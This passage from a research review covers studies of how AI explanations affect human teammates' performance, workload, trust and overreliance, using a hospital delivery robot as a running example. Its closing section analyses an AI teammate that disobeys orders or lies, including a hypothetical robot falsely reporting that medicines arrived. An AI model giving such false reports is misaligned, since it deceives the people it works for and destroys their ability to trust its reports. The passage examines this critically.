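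In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of explanation and ten without any. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them with multiple-choice questions about Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

| Level | Example of a question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant difference |
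| Comprehension | Does the robot consider the amount of wood in the chest when it makes a decision? | Phrases better than no explanation, trees better than phrases |
| Projection | What will the robot do next if the person repeats her current action? | Only trees significantly better than no explanation |

Perception probably failed to improve because everyone could already see the game from the robot's point of view in a corner of the screen. The projection results are what one would hope for from a display of the whole policy. But the participants only had to watch and answer questions.

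In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft played the game themselves. Each built the house alone, then built it three more times with the robot, once with each kind of explanation and once without any. The researchers told participants they were working with three different robots, although the program was the same each time. Before the round with decision trees, a tutorial checked that participants could read one.

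The results depended on how fast people had built the house alone. The 13 slower builders, whom Paleja and colleagues call novices, finished significantly sooner with status phrases than without explanations. With the trees, they were significantly slower than with the phrases and not significantly faster than without explanations. Since the trees included the information in the phrases, the extra detail seems to have used up the time the phrases saved.

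The 17 faster builders, or experts, took longer with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the robot already behaved much as an experienced player would expect, so the experts learned little from the explanations and were distracted by them. Half the participants saw explanations of both parts of the policy, while the other half saw only how the robot chose its own jobs. The experts in the second group finished significantly sooner than those in the first, which fits the suggestion that explanations distracted them.

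These findings come from small groups that the researchers formed after the fact, when they noticed two clusters in how long people took to build the house alone. Even the "novices" knew the game well. The slowdown among experts was barely statistically significant (t = 2.09), and the test combined the rounds with phrases and the rounds with trees, so it doesn't show that each kind of explanation slowed experts down on its own.

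Paleja and colleagues attribute the results to information overload, but their workload questionnaire showed no significant differences between the kinds of explanation. Either the questionnaire didn't detect the extra effort or people lost time for another reason, such as looking away from what they were building. The researchers didn't vary the size of the trees, so the experiment can't show how much detail would have been too much.

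Neither group built significantly faster with the trees, but participants still rated the robot that showed the trees as a better teammate, closer to them and more intelligent than the robot without explanations. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the trees for everyone.

### Adding one level at a time

Chen and colleagues' transparency model suggests a more gradual test, in which researchers start with an agent's goals and proposed action, then add its reasoning, and finally its predictions and their uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues (2016) did this in a study of people who managed several unmanned vehicles with advice from an agent. The National Academies quote the results:

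| Information added | Correct use of the agent's advice | Correct rejection of its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Up 11% | Up 12% |
| Uncertainty, in addition to reasoning | Up 2% | Up 14% |

The last level helped people reject bad advice but hardly helped them use good advice. Trust rose with each level, and participants didn't report a higher workload. In this study, more explanation kept helping up to the highest level the researchers tested.

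*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) reports a less favourable result with a faster task. In the study, 180 people defended cities from missiles in an online game. Some missiles were heading for a city and others were harmless, and moving clouds hid part of the screen. An agent that judged four in five missiles correctly showed each participant its assessment in only one of six ways.

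The table compares people's scores when they aimed by themselves using the display and when they had no help. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of dangerous missiles they hit with the share of their hits that were on dangerous missiles.

| Display | Level of the model | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes that mark dangerous and harmless missiles | 1 | −0.04 |
| Numbers that rank the missiles by priority | 1 | +0.05 |
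| Squares that are larger for more urgent missiles | 2 | +0.04 |
| The path of each missile | 2 | +0.04 |
| Lines that connect the agent's next targets in order | 3 | −0.08 |
| A graph of the team's performance | 3 | +0.01 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that level 1 displays led to better performance, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on the priority numbers. The two level 1 displays had opposite effects that nearly cancelled out, while both level 2 displays helped. A display's design seems to have mattered at least as much as its level. People reported more trust with the level 2 displays than with level 1, and their reported workload didn't differ significantly.

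The paper also contradicts itself about whether a display should inform people's decisions or guide them to a particular choice. The abstract favours informing, but the discussion at one point favours guiding. The scores support the abstract. On average, the three displays the researchers classed as informative raised the score by 0.03, and the three that guided people lowered it by 0.03.

These results don't directly contradict those of Mercado and colleagues, whose participants received the higher levels in addition to the lower ones. Daronnat and colleagues tested each display separately, and some of the displays fit Chen's levels only loosely. For instance, a graph of past performance isn't much of a prediction.

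*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the workings of automatic devices in individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions). In the third, the automation carried out whole operating procedures and had its own displays, much like an agent, and Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the benefits again.

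One possible reason is that an interlock has one job, so a small display can show nearly everything an operator needs to know. A system that carries out a procedure makes many connected decisions, and an operator has to follow them while watching the plant. The third experiment didn't isolate this difference from others, such as the new display design, so Skraaning and Jamieson only advise caution about applying the earlier results to agents.

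### Why the reviews disagree

In a meta-analysis, Sargent and colleagues (2023) averaged the effects of automation transparency across many experiments. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, they found that more transparency produced a large improvement in the accuracy of teams of people and automation and a medium improvement in their speed. It also increased people's situation awareness and made them depend more on the automation.

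Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* concluded more cautiously that the evidence from ten studies did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average in studies of this kind. Transparency may still have an effect. If ten experiments give widely different results, their average can be positive but too uncertain to rule out zero.

A third review agrees with Sargent and colleagues. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, examined 17 controlled experiments relevant to safety-critical work. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites their review as one of two that found transparency generally helpful.

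The reviews may disagree partly because they measure different things. A person advised by a machine can make better decisions by accepting more of its correct advice or by rejecting more of its wrong advice. Suppose a machine is right in 75 cases out of 100, and a person accepts 80 per cent of its correct advice and rejects half of its wrong advice. She makes 72.5 correct decisions on average. If an explanation leads her to accept 90 per cent of the correct advice but doesn't change how much wrong advice she rejects, her total rises to 80. The explanation would then look like a clear success in an analysis of overall accuracy but show no effect in an analysis of how well people catch errors.

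*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75 per cent of the time. When the program showed more of its reasoning, the students accepted more of its correct advice but did not reject more of its wrong advice. The same problem appears with other kinds of explanation. The students also decided faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the program more when they saw more of its reasoning.

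"Transparency" also means very different things in different experiments. It can be the raw data behind a piece of advice, the program's confidence, or an account of its algorithm. The National Academies committee found so much variation that it asked for research on which kinds of information are most useful in real time.

Even the effect of uncertainty information seems to depend on its form. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the uncertainty was about specific conditions, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The 2024 experiment with students tested a general label that described the program as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label was "somewhat", participants rejected more advice, both right and wrong, so they gained nothing overall. A specific doubt may be more useful because people know what to check.

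An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. If Paleja and colleagues had pooled their novices and experts, the time status phrases saved novices might have cancelled out the time experts lost. A meta-analysis that included such a result could report no effect, even though the explanations had affected both groups.

Results can vary even within a single task. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) again had people choose between unmanned vehicles. This time, the fuller display made decisions faster but not more accurate. When they combined the data from all their experiments with this task, however, fuller displays improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload. This is good evidence that explanations help people judge a recommendation in this kind of task, but not that they help someone who is building a house at the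 same time.

### How an explanation can save work or add to it

An explanation saves a person effort when it does something she would otherwise have to do. In the 2024 experiment, participants had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and adjust these figures for conditions such as rain. The fuller display showed the program's adjusted scores in bar charts. Participants could check the program's calculation instead of doing it all themselves, which may be why they decided faster and found the work easier.

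*Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* gives the example of a robot that reports what caused unusual conditions on the road, so that people don't have to guess. It also notes that long descriptions and complicated animations can add to a person's workload. Most studies that the National Academies cite found that transparency did not increase reported workload. An exception is a study by Kunze and colleagues (2019), in which information about the system's uncertainty increased workload but also helped people take over from the automation.

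A method from information theory, the information bottleneck, can express this trade-off as a formula. Let X be the whole situation, T the robot's message, and Y what the porter needs to know. Each message gets a score:

score = I(T; Y) − λ × I(T; X)

I(T; Y) is how much she learns from the message about what she needs to know. I(T; X) is how much information about the situation she has to take in to understand the message. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The number λ sets how much each bit she has to take in counts against the message.

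As an illustration, suppose the porter wants to know which corridor the delivery robot will take. Three facts vary independently, and each is true half the time: corridor A is crowded, a ward on corridor B is resting, and the robot's battery is more than half full. The robot takes B only if A is crowded and no ward on B is resting. The battery has no effect on its choice. If λ is 0.3, the possible messages score as follows:

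| Message | Useful information | Information to take in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 0.81 bits | 3 bits | −0.09 |
| The crowd and the resting ward | 0.81 bits | 2 bits | 0.21 |
| The crowd only | 0.31 bits | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| "I'm taking A" or "I'm taking B" | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.57 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The announcement scores highest because it tells the porter only what she needs to know for this trip. It contains less than one bit because the robot takes A three times out of four, so she could often have guessed its choice. The full list of facts scores lower than saying nothing, even though it is accurate and lets her work out what the robot will choose.

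This could explain why status phrases helped the Minecraft novices more than the trees did. A player who is waiting for planks mostly needs to know whether the robot is making them. The formula also fits the results for experts. If an experienced porter can already predict what will happen in the corridor, I(T; Y) is zero for her, but she still has to process the message, so any message scores lower than no message.

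The result changes if the porter wants to know something else. If she has to correct the robot's rule, Y is the rule itself, and she learns very little about it from an announcement about one trip. The trees would be much more useful for that, as the projection questions in Paleja and colleagues' first experiment suggest.

An important weakness of the formula is that it measures human effort in bits, which don't capture how hard a message is to read. A chart and a page of figures can contain the same information but take very different amounts of time to understand. Researchers also can't observe a person's λ directly. They would have to estimate it from experiments, and it would change whenever her workload did.

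### When people have little time or attention to spare

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, tested whether a fuller explanation is more useful to people in a hurry. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a program's choice of unmanned vehicle. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A fuller explanation improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

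The explanations were therefore still useful under time pressure. But designers can't expect a better display to make up for giving people less time. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that people may process the extra information differently when they have to hurry.

Whether more explanation helps also depends on the person. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared the effects of giving participants no explanation, a medium one or a full one for a program's advice on similar missions. More explanation made participants with better control of their attention more accurate, but it did not help those with poorer control. The National Academies cite other studies in which the effect of transparency depended on the operator's personality, and too much information sometimes did harm.

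Explanations hindered the experts in Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft study, but other studies don't suggest that they hinder experts generally. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites experiments in realistic settings with professionals, including soldiers, ship navigators and nuclear plant operators, which generally found that transparency improved performance. The Minecraft experts were people who built quickly, whereas a plant operator's expertise includes supervising automatic equipment, so she may know which part of a display to check and when.

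The type of task may matter more than expertise. In most of the experiments with unmanned vehicles, the participant's whole job was to judge the advice, so reading the explanation was part of the task. In Minecraft, nobody placed parts while the player was reading a tree. But the type of task can't fully explain the difference. In an earlier experiment (2023), Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants a second task without automation, and transparency still improved accuracy without increasing workload.

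### When an explanation pays for itself

Whether an explanation is worth the time it takes depends on how often the system makes mistakes. In a hypothetical example, the delivery robot shows a nurse an explanation before each trip, which takes her 6 seconds to read. She notices 20 per cent of the robot's errors in time to prevent them without the explanation, and 70 per cent with it. The ward loses 500 seconds for each error she misses.

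If the robot makes an error on a fraction p of its trips, the explanation saves on average

p × (0.70 − 0.20) × 500 = 250p seconds per trip

It costs 6 seconds, so it pays only if 250p is greater than 6:

p > 6 ÷ 250 = 0.024

Reading the robot's explanations saves time overall only if the robot is wrong on more than 2.4 per cent of its trips. The nurse spends 600 seconds reading explanations for 100 trips. This saves the ward 1,250 seconds if the robot makes 5 errors on those trips, but only 250 seconds if it makes 1.

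In general, the break-even error rate is

reading time ÷ (increase in error detection × cost of an error)

Small changes in the situation can move it a long way:

| Situation | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.4% |
| An interruption doubles the reading time to 12 seconds | 4.8% |
| An experienced nurse already notices 60% of errors without the explanation | 12% |
| An error costs only 50 seconds | 24% |
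| An error costs 50,000 seconds | 0.024% |

The experienced nurse resembles the Minecraft experts. She reads as fast as her colleague and notices the same share of errors, but the explanation helps her much less because she would have caught most of them without it.

By the same calculation, an explanation can lose its value as a system improves. Suppose an update reduces the robot's error rate from 4 to 1 per cent. The explanation is as accurate as before, but it now takes more time than it saves. It is still worthwhile if the remaining errors are very serious. A box of dressings delivered to the wrong ward wastes a few minutes, but the wrong medicine could harm a patient, and that harm can't be properly measured in seconds.

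The formula leaves out false alarms, where an explanation leads the nurse to stop the robot when it was right. If that happened on 1 per cent more of the correct trips and took 60 seconds each time, the break-even rate would rise only slightly, to about 2.6 per cent. The formula is also valid only if the explanation helps her notice errors. An explanation that makes a wrong decision look more convincing takes time and increases the damage.

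### Giving the explanation at a better time

A designer can sometimes avoid these problems by giving the explanation when the person isn't busy. The National Academies committee advises keeping long explanations for quieter moments, though this is its opinion, not an experimental result. The committee also wants research on whether a display should show information continuously, in sequence or only on request.

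An explanation given before the task takes time only once, rather than on every trip. If the robot in the hypothetical example makes an error on 2 per cent of its trips, explaining itself on every trip would take 6 seconds and save 5, so the team would lose time. If a half-hour lesson on the robot's policy improved the nurse's detection of errors by the same amount, it would save 5 seconds on each later trip. The team would recover the half hour after 360 trips, as long as she remembered the lesson and nobody changed the policy in the meantime.

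Paleja and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether this works. Their participants had a tutorial before they used the trees, but the trees then stayed on the screen throughout the game. A follow-up experiment could let people study the trees beforehand and show them only status phrases while they build. If Paleja and colleagues' first experiment is a guide, people would learn to predict the robot from the trees, and novices would still benefit from the phrases.

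Explanations on demand let people decide when they have time to read. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) compared this with displays that always showed either less or more of the program's reasoning. People who had a choice asked for the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, but they didn't use the advice more accurately than people with a fixed display. The fuller fixed display didn't improve accuracy in those experiments either, so there may have been little to gain from asking for it.

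People asked for more information when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have been more serious. The break-even formula gives as much weight to how serious an error is as to how likely it is, so people who choose this way will skip some of the explanations most worth reading. They also can't ask about a mistake they have no reason to suspect. A hospital might therefore have the robot explain itself automatically before it delivers dangerous medicines and leave the nurse to ask about everything else.

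Finally, people can study explanations in an after-action review, a meeting where a team goes over finished work. At the end of a shift, the porter and an engineer could replay the three or four trips on which the robot surprised her and find out what it would have done if the ward had not been resting. They would have time for a decision tree, or even a slow search for the smallest set of facts that settled a choice. They could also check each explanation against the robot's log.

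A review cannot save a delivery that has already gone wrong, so the porter still needs a short status message or warning during the shift. Reviews also make unusual trips look more important than they are, because nobody discusses the uneventful ones. The team could correct for this by including a few ordinary trips in the review and asking the porter to predict the robot's choice on each before she sees it.

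## Explanations that make people trust wrong answers

An explanation can also do harm by making a wrong decision look right. Suppose the delivery robot's map still marks corridor A as closed an hour after the cleaners have left, so the robot heads down corridor B, where patients are resting. If it says nothing, the porter may wonder why and check, but if it says "I compared three routes and B scored best", she may decide that it plans carefully and return to her own work.

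People can treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and hardly use its content. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several experiments in which explanations raised people's trust in an AI system's advice, in one of them regardless of the explanation's quality. It also describes two biases that can strengthen the effect. People favour reasons that confirm what they already believe, and if they see the advice before thinking about the problem, their own answer tends to stay close to it.

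### Testing an AI that is no better than its users

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised in many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their scores, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

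Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87 per cent on the beer reviews, 85 per cent on the book reviews and 67 per cent on the test questions.

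The main experiment had about 100 people in each condition. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. The others saw one of three kinds of explanation as well:

- reasons for the recommended answer only
- reasons for the two most likely answers
- an adaptive version, which gave reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low

For the reviews, the reasons were highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI, although in one version of the adaptive condition a researcher picked convincing phrases by hand. For the law school questions, a researcher wrote arguments of one or two sentences. Participants found out after each answer whether they were right, and they earned more for correct answers.

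On all three tasks, every kind of team was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. For example, on beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89 per cent, compared with 82 for unaided people and 84 for the AI. People who also saw reasons for the recommended answer scored 88 per cent (p = 0.24), and no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task compared with showing just the recommendation and confidence.

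These averages combined two opposite effects. Seeing reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on beer reviews and law school questions, less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed them and become more careful.

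A hypothetical case shows how overreliance can vanish from an average. An AI is right on 84 per cent of reviews, and its explanations lead people to accept 2 percentage points more of its correct advice and 10 points more of its wrong advice. With only two possible answers, the change in accuracy is

0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08 percentage points

The team's score has hardly moved, although people now miss many more of the AI's mistakes.

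The adaptive explanations made people agree less often with the AI when its confidence was low, but didn't significantly raise their scores. Perhaps this was because people still had to catch its high-confidence mistakes and find the right answer themselves whenever they doubted the AI's. On beer reviews, 53 per cent of people found the hand-picked explanations useful, compared with 38 per cent for the AI's own, but the hand-picked ones didn't make people significantly more accurate. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people judge the advice, and that making it as convincing as possible may be the wrong goal.

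### How much reasoning to show

Complacency is a tendency to check an automatic system too little because it usually works. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether complacency depends on how much of its reasoning an agent shows. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles and decided whether to accept an agent's suggested route changes, some of which were wrong. Each group saw the agent's reasoning at one of three levels of detail, and the researchers counted how often participants in each group accepted wrong suggestions.

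In the first experiment, participants had information only about the convoy's current route. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding an ambiguous piece of information made them more complacent again, reduced their performance and left their trust less well matched to the agent's reliability. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route. The amount of reasoning they could see had little effect on their complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

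Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings can offset some of the harm from badly fitting explanations. One possible reason is that operators in the first experiment had no independent information about the alternative route, so accepting the agent's suggestion was easiest when its message was ambiguous. Mercado and colleagues found that people rejected more bad advice with each added level of transparency, so the content of the extra information may matter more than the amount.

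### The average effect of explanations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

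Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to this second comparison. Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified images of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, an AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are better at recognizing when to overrule the AI.

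Their suggestion that researchers put less effort into studying explanations may be premature. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the same experiments and finds that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback. In most of the experiments, participants never learned whether their answers were right.

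| Participants saw explanations and | Number of results | Human-AI team against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| got no feedback | 148 | g = −0.31 |
| learned the right answers | 24 | g = 0.30 |

The first figure is clearly below zero, but the second is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how far to trust them. But none of the experiments varied only feedback, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Bansal and colleagues' participants also gained nothing from explanations, even though they received feedback after every answer.

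### Explanations written by language models

Most of these experiments used systems that could only highlight words, list factors or send short prepared messages, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, each participant made a decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then made a final decision. In the first half, both the participants and the model had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. In the second half, participants also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality suited the job, and the researchers told them the model didn't have it. One group saw none of the model's reasoning, one saw a short version and one saw a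 long version.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model, first half | Agreement with the model, second half | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in every group used the extra rating, but those who saw reasoning used it less. They deferred to the model more often even though they knew it lacked an important fact. The short version of the reasoning had about the same effect as the long one.

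The effects are small. Chen and colleagues report that showing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, so part of their smaller gain may come from starting higher. Participants also got no feedback on their answers. Even so, the situation is common at work. A nurse may know that a patient moved to Ward 5 ten minutes ago, but a well-argued message from the robot about the best route to Ward 6 gives her a reason to doubt herself.

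People also overlook faults in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short story, a verdict on whether the behaviour in it was acceptable, and a chain of reasoning for that verdict. They left some chains intact and planted one kind of error in each of the others, then asked each person directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

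| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A step or fact left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice and also the most common in the reasoning of six models the researchers examined. This makes it more worrying that models left hints and patient details unmentioned in tests of faithfulness, because readers are unlikely to notice that a factor has been left out. Models asked to find the planted errors also found omissions hardest to notice, so a second model may not be a reliable safeguard.

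Confident phrases such as "without doubt" also lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 40 per cent compared with a neutral tone, but hardly changed how much they agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82). Park and colleagues regard moral questions as a worst case because there are no agreed answers against which to check the reasoning. But people reading a chatbot's answer at work may miss more errors than the study's participants did, because they aren't usually asked whether the answer contains one.

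The evidence is mixed on whether links to sources are a better safeguard than reasoning. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. They also found that people's trust didn't always follow the quality of the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers and another in which citations raised trust even though they gave only weak support.

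*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects the claims in a language model's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on its answers didn't fall significantly (p = 0.31). Several made few changes to the answers because they were short of time. Trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire about it can show an improvement even when people's behaviour hasn't changed.

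Showing people arguments for more than one answer may make them less likely to trust a wrong one. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people estimated how likely a model's guess was to be right before and after an exchange with the model. Seeing the guess without arguments multiplied the odds they gave it by about 5. When they also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers, the factor was about 3, and they were more accurate when the guess was wrong. However, the study found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

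Overreliance is also harder to measure with language models than with older systems. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models' answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A researcher can count how often people accept a wrong label on a beer review, but it is harder to decide what to count when a nurse accepts a three-paragraph answer with one bad sentence.

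### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from getting it right, so overreliance is not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task itself, so people had little reason to check. Explanations that are easier to check should therefore reduce overreliance.

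They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which a person could reach from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people in a pilot. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Across five studies with 731 people, the researchers changed the cost of checking and the reward for a right answer:

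- **The size of the maze.** On grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path didn't measurably reduce overreliance. On a grid of 50 by 50, where solving the maze alone was hard work, it did.
- **The form of the explanation.** Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than a highlighted path, and were no better than having no explanation. People had to trace each word on the maze.
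- **How obvious the error was.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.
- **The reward.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

In the fifth study, people placed a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance without forcing people to think, for example by making them wait. But the maze is an unusually favourable case. The explanations were designed so that every wrong answer had a visible fault, and anyone can recognize a wall. Real systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons, and an explanation whose fault is hard to see could be quick to read and still mislead people.

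### Reasons that a person can verify

Fok and Weld argue more broadly that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. A highlighted path does this, and so does a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace. Highlighted words in a film review don't, because a review can praise the special effects at length and still end by calling the film terrible.

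They support the claim with a table of 29 published results. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did equally well when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but they classified the explanations themselves, and only five cases allowed verification.

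We can apply both arguments to the delivery robot, using hypothetical numbers. Suppose it chooses the wrong corridor on 5 per cent of trips, and each error delays the porter by 600 seconds. A check that catches every error saves her an average of 0.05 × 600 = 30 seconds per trip, so it is worth making only if it takes less than 30 seconds.

| The robot's explanation | What the porter must do to check | Time | Worth checking? |
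|---|---|---|---|
| None | Walk to both corridors | 180 seconds | No |
| "My model preferred B" | Walk to both corridors | 180 seconds | No |
| "Corridor A is closed" | Look at the door | 5 seconds | Yes |

The explanation "My model preferred B" may be true, but it gives her nothing to check. If it also makes the robot sound competent, it is worse than no explanation. In the example that opens this section, "Corridor A is closed" would have let her discover that the map was outdated, because she could have seen that the door was open.

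Even that explanation lets the porter verify only part of the decision. A closed door rules out corridor A, but doesn't show that corridor B is better than the basement. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem with a maze where people must find the nearest of three exits. They expect that showing only the path to the recommended exit would hardly help, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. The robot could likewise say, "A is closed and the basement lift is broken", which gives the porter two things to check.

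Fok and Weld also separate verifiability from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes how the system really reached its answer. They think faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A formally checked proof is an extreme example, since it establishes a theorem however the model found it. But someone who works with the same robot for months also needs to predict what it will do, and an unfaithful explanation that justifies one trip can mislead her about later ones. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand a system better over time.

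For many decisions, people have nothing to verify at the time. A judge who sees which factors led a program to predict that a defendant will reoffend can't check the prediction, because the outcome lies in the future. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that chatbot users can look up a fact elsewhere or ask for another answer, which is often impossible for users of decision-support systems. When users can't check a system's output, a designer may do better to show how often the system has been right in similar cases.

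Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of overreliance, which counts any acceptance of an answer that turns out to be wrong. If a system is right 99.999 per cent of the time and a person only 60 per cent, they argue, she is sensible to accept its answer, even when it is wrong. They would instead judge whether she relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what she could know. By that standard, some of the overreliance in experiments is reasonable. The hiring managers' behaviour is harder to excuse, because they knew that the model lacked a rating they had in front of them.

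### Trust after disobedience or a lie

A collaborator may also want an explanation because the system has broken a rule. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that explanations raised people's trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order, but lowered their trust in one that had lied.

The delivery robot example suggests a possible reason for the difference. If the porter tells the robot to use corridor A and it takes B, it might explain that a patient's bed was blocking A. She learns that the robot was still trying to make the delivery, and she can check whether the bed was there. If the robot told a nurse that her medicines had arrived when they hadn't, it might explain that it wanted to stop her from calling the pharmacy. The nurse learns that the robot will give false reports when they suit its purpose, so she has reason to doubt the explanation too.

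Higher trust after disobedience isn't necessarily deserved. A robot that ignored an order because of a faulty sensor could give the same explanation about a bed, and a porter who didn't check would trust it just as much. To find out whether explanations help people after misconduct, researchers would have to measure whether people can tell good reasons for disobeying from bad ones.

The explanation people want also depends on how much autonomy the system has, which Hauptman and colleagues have studied in teams of people and AI. If the porter approves each route, she needs the reason before the robot leaves, while she can still stop it. If the robot chooses for itself, she may prefer to hear only about unusual trips, and by then the robot may already have acted on its mistake. An explanation such as "I ignored your order because a bed was blocking corridor A at 11.02" would help her more than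 a general assurance that the robot had weighed the options, because she can check it against the camera recording.
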